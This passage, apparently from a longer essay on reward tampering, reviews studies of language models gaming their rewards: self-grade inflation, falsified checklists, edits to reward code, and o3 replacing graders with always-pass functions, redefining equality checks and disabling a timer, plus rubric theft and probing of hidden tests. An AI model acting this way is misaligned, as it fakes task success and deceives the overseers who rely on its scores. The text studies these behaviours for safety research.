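A language model can find an easy exploit, such as one that uses a cloth or a bucket, much sooner than a small reinforcement learner, which may take a long time to find one by chance. The same competence can keep the language model from finding anything better.

### Models that grade their own work

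Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, begin by proving that an optimal agent always tampers under three conditions: rewards lie between 0 and 1, one tampering action is always available and always brings a reward of 1, and honest work brings at most *r* per step, where *r* is less than 1. Each step of honest work gives up at least 1 − *r*, and the agent can't make up the loss later because tampering already brings the maximum reward at every step.

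The proof is about optimal agents, so Africa and Ting also trained two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models classified film reviews, did single-digit arithmetic or summarised news stories in one sentence. Training used REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, for 500 rounds. There were three set-ups:

- The model answered and then graded its answer between 0 and 1, and this grade was its reward.
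- The model answered and graded itself in the same way, but its reward came from an external score of the answer.
- The model only answered, and its reward came from the external score.

When Llama graded its own summaries and the grade set its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed at about 0.05. When the summaries were scored externally and Llama gave no grade, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. Africa and Ting measure *grade inflation* as the average grade minus the average accuracy. When grades set the reward, inflation reached about 0.92 for summaries and 0.20 for film reviews. Mistral also inflated its grades in arithmetic but still got 75 percent of the answers right, so a model can tamper with its reward and still do the task.

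Decoupling the grade from the reward reduced grade inflation on summaries from about 0.92 to about 0.55. After decoupling, inflation on arithmetic and film reviews was close to zero or negative. Since the model had no incentive to inflate a grade that didn't affect its reward, Africa and Ting treat the remaining 0.55 as ordinary overconfidence. Some of it may also come from the external score for summaries, ROUGE, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference text, so a good summary can score low.

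This is an unusually simple kind of input tampering. It is as if the cleaning robot were rewarded according to its own report of how much trash was left. The reward contained no information about the quality of the summaries, so training did not favor better ones. The experiment doesn't show that either model foresaw the effect of a high grade, because REINFORCE would make high grades more likely even in a model that understood nothing about its training.

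"Decoupled" also means something different here than in decoupled approval, where the agent still learns from feedback it could corrupt. Africa and Ting replaced the self-grade with a trusted external score, which is possible only where such a score exists. They warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades even when the grades don't affect its reward, for instance to influence whether people deploy it.

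### From flattery to editing the reward function

In 2024, Carson Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that rewarded cheating, and found that the models could go on to edit their own reward function. In *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024), McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues gave OpenAI models the same five tasks, with minor changes.

The tasks allow increasingly serious misbehavior. The first two reward flattery, which is reward hacking without tampering. In the next two, the model gets a high reward by editing a checklist so that unfinished work looks finished. Since the checklist determines the reward, this is input tampering. In the last task, the model can change the code that computes its reward. The researchers used this task only for testing, not training.

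McKee-Reid and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini by *expert iteration*. They collected many attempts at a task, kept those that scored above a threshold and trained the model to imitate them. In one version, the model had one attempt per conversation. In the other, it had up to five, and after each failure it saw its reward and had to reflect on how to improve. The models trained on single attempts never edited the reward function, although two of the three runs ended early because they produced too few successful attempts to train on. With reflection, two of three runs produced a model that occasionally edited the reward function. One such model wrote that it would "modify it to return a positive value instead", to trick the oversight into giving it a higher score.

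Even without training, models falsified checklists when they could reflect on their failures. GPT-4o-mini never falsified the checklist in 10,000 separate attempts at one of the checklist tasks, but with reflection it did so in 2 percent of conversations. Other models did so in up to 97 percent. No model edited the reward function through reflection alone.

In these results, language models found ways to cheat by reasoning rather than by random exploration. Seeing a low reward made cheating much more common, but models sometimes cheated without seeing one. GPT-4o falsified the checklist in 0.2 percent of separate attempts, and the trained models that edited the reward function did so in a single attempt, without reflection. The tasks also made cheating unusually likely because honest work could not earn a high reward, so every example that passed the threshold involved cheating. McKee-Reid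 and colleagues add that some of the apparent deception was confusion, because the model was trying to finish the work on the checklist after it had been told in the prompt that it was too late.

### Frontier models and their graders

Tampering also occurs in tests that were not designed to reward it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave programming and research tasks to o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, and reported the results in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one task, o3 tampered with the reward function by replacing the function that judged its program with one that always reported success. In another, it did so by redefining the test for equality so that any answer matched the correct one.

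A third task asked for a fast program. o3's code looked up the correct answer, which the scoring system had already computed, and returned it. Returning the stored answer would not alone have been tampering, but the code also disabled a step that the timer relied on, so the program appeared to take almost no time. Disabling that step was input tampering, so the submission contained both kinds of reward hacking.

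METR found reward hacking in 0.7 percent of o3's runs on one large set of tasks. It was more than 43 times as common across a second set, and occurred in every run of one task there. This may be because o3 could read the whole scoring function in the second set, although those tasks may also have been harder. These rates count both tampering and answer copying, so they don't measure tampering alone.

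Ignorance doesn't seem to explain the behaviour. After o3 had planned to look up the answer in the timed task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intentions, and it said no every time. METR also tried adding instructions to another task, with 20 runs for each wording. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, gives the share of runs in which o3 planned to cheat:

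| Added instruction | Runs with a plan to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The result will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

The rate stayed high under all the instructions, which matters more than the differences between them, since a single run accounts for 5 percentage points.

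METR did not reward o3 for its test scores, so a reward-maximising planner would have had no reason to cheat. METR thinks o3 learned to cheat when cheating brought reward in training, and kept cheating in tests that resembled training. The cheating might also come from a goal of scoring well, or from a mistaken belief that the test was part of training.

In most of the cases reported in 2026, agents obtained answers or information about the grader rather than changing it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to the companies' most capable internal models. Rogero quotes the full report as finding that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, tried to reward hack in about 80 percent of its attempts at an early version of one set of tasks, using elaborate methods to steal the grading rubric from the testing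 software. In June, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, hid code in its trial submissions to find out about a hidden set of tests. It cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In August, METR reported that the agents in a cyber evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to understand how its scorer worked.

An agent that steals a rubric leaves the grader intact, but it learns how the grader works, which makes the grader easier to tamper with. Hiding the rubric better would prevent the theft, while preventing an agent from replacing the grader requires keeping the grader's code out of the agent's reach.

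Punishing the agent for cheating is less reliable than either. METR warns that penalizing detected cheating also rewards cheating that the monitor misses, and recommends using the monitor to find and fix flaws in the scoring function instead. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports that penalties stopped the hacks the monitor detected, but the models still learned those it missed. The paper proposes leaving the reward unchanged and using the monitor to decide which of the model's parameters each experience may change.

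### A habit or a goal

Turner's distinction between a habit of tampering and a goal of getting reward is hard to apply to o3, because either could lead it to replace the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. If the model's behaviour follows those beliefs, it is acting at least partly on what it thinks the grader rewards, which the paper calls *reward-seeking*.

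Two copies of the same model were trained on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The documents described only these preferences, never how a model behaved. Each copy was then given a programming task that it could complete only by using a certain editing tool, and had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool.

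| Version of o3 in training, before any safety training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behavior depended far more on its beliefs about the grader. It also sided with the grader more often on harmless programming style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. Its preferences between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little during training, so it had not just become more responsive to everything it read.

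A model that breaks a promise, or uses the quotation marks it thinks the grader prefers, is not tampering, because it leaves the grader unchanged. Another part of the work connects reward-seeking with tampering. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on programming tasks with automatic tests, and both learned to pass by editing the test files. Højmark and colleagues gave these models, and the versions from before this training, the invented documents about programming style. They measured how much more often a model used a style when it believed that the grader, rather than some other party, preferred it. On average, this difference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for one model and from 2 to 15 for the other.

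The documents never mentioned test files, so the models that learned to edit tests seem to have learned something more general than covering a camera, as the cleaning robot did. This fits the view that Turner's argument is weaker for language models, because they already have information about graders before reinforcement learning begins.

This evidence is limited because the trend in o3 comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and training on invented documents may change a model in unintended ways. Reward-seeking also doesn't imply tampering, because a model that seeks its grader's approval may do good work whenever that is the easiest way to get it.

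### What carries over to planners with a separate evaluator

The experiments support part of the case about model-based agents, that good predictions don't prevent tampering. When asked, o3 could say that its plan went against the user's wishes, but knowing this had not stopped it from making the plan. A planner that correctly predicts the trash will stay on the floor, but scores plans only by their reward, has the same fault. A better understanding of the task would not be enough to fix either one.

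These experiments provide much less evidence about whether an evaluator that scores the trash would solve the problem, because none of the agents had one. The theorems of Everitt and colleagues concern a planner that computes a known score for each predicted future and picks the highest. A language model may write that it wants to finish the task honestly, but nothing guarantees that this sentence determines its next action. The theorems therefore don't apply to it, and whether it edits its grader is not evidence for or against them.

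The results on reward-seeking are more relevant to planners that learn their evaluator, because they show that training on a grader's scores can make a system give more weight to the grader, even when its developers want something else. An evaluator like Dreamer's might change in the same direction, but probably through a different process, because Dreamer explicitly trains part of its evaluator to predict reward and has no earlier training on text about graders.

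A more direct experiment could build a planner from a language model. The model would predict the results of several plans, including one that edits the tests, and a separate rule would score those predictions. One version of the rule would score the predicted test report, and another would score how well the predicted program works. If the planner chose to edit the tests only under the first version, the difference would have to come from the scoring rule, because the same model made the predictions in both cases.

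Such a planner would also record the score it gave each plan, so researchers could tell whether it had considered and rejected tampering or had never considered it. This was hard to tell with Qwen3-235B-Instruct and the bucket. Written reasoning is a poor substitute for a record of scores. Højmark and colleagues cite a test in which Anthropic examined the internals of Claude Opus 4.8 during training. Anthropic found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning had mentioned grading.
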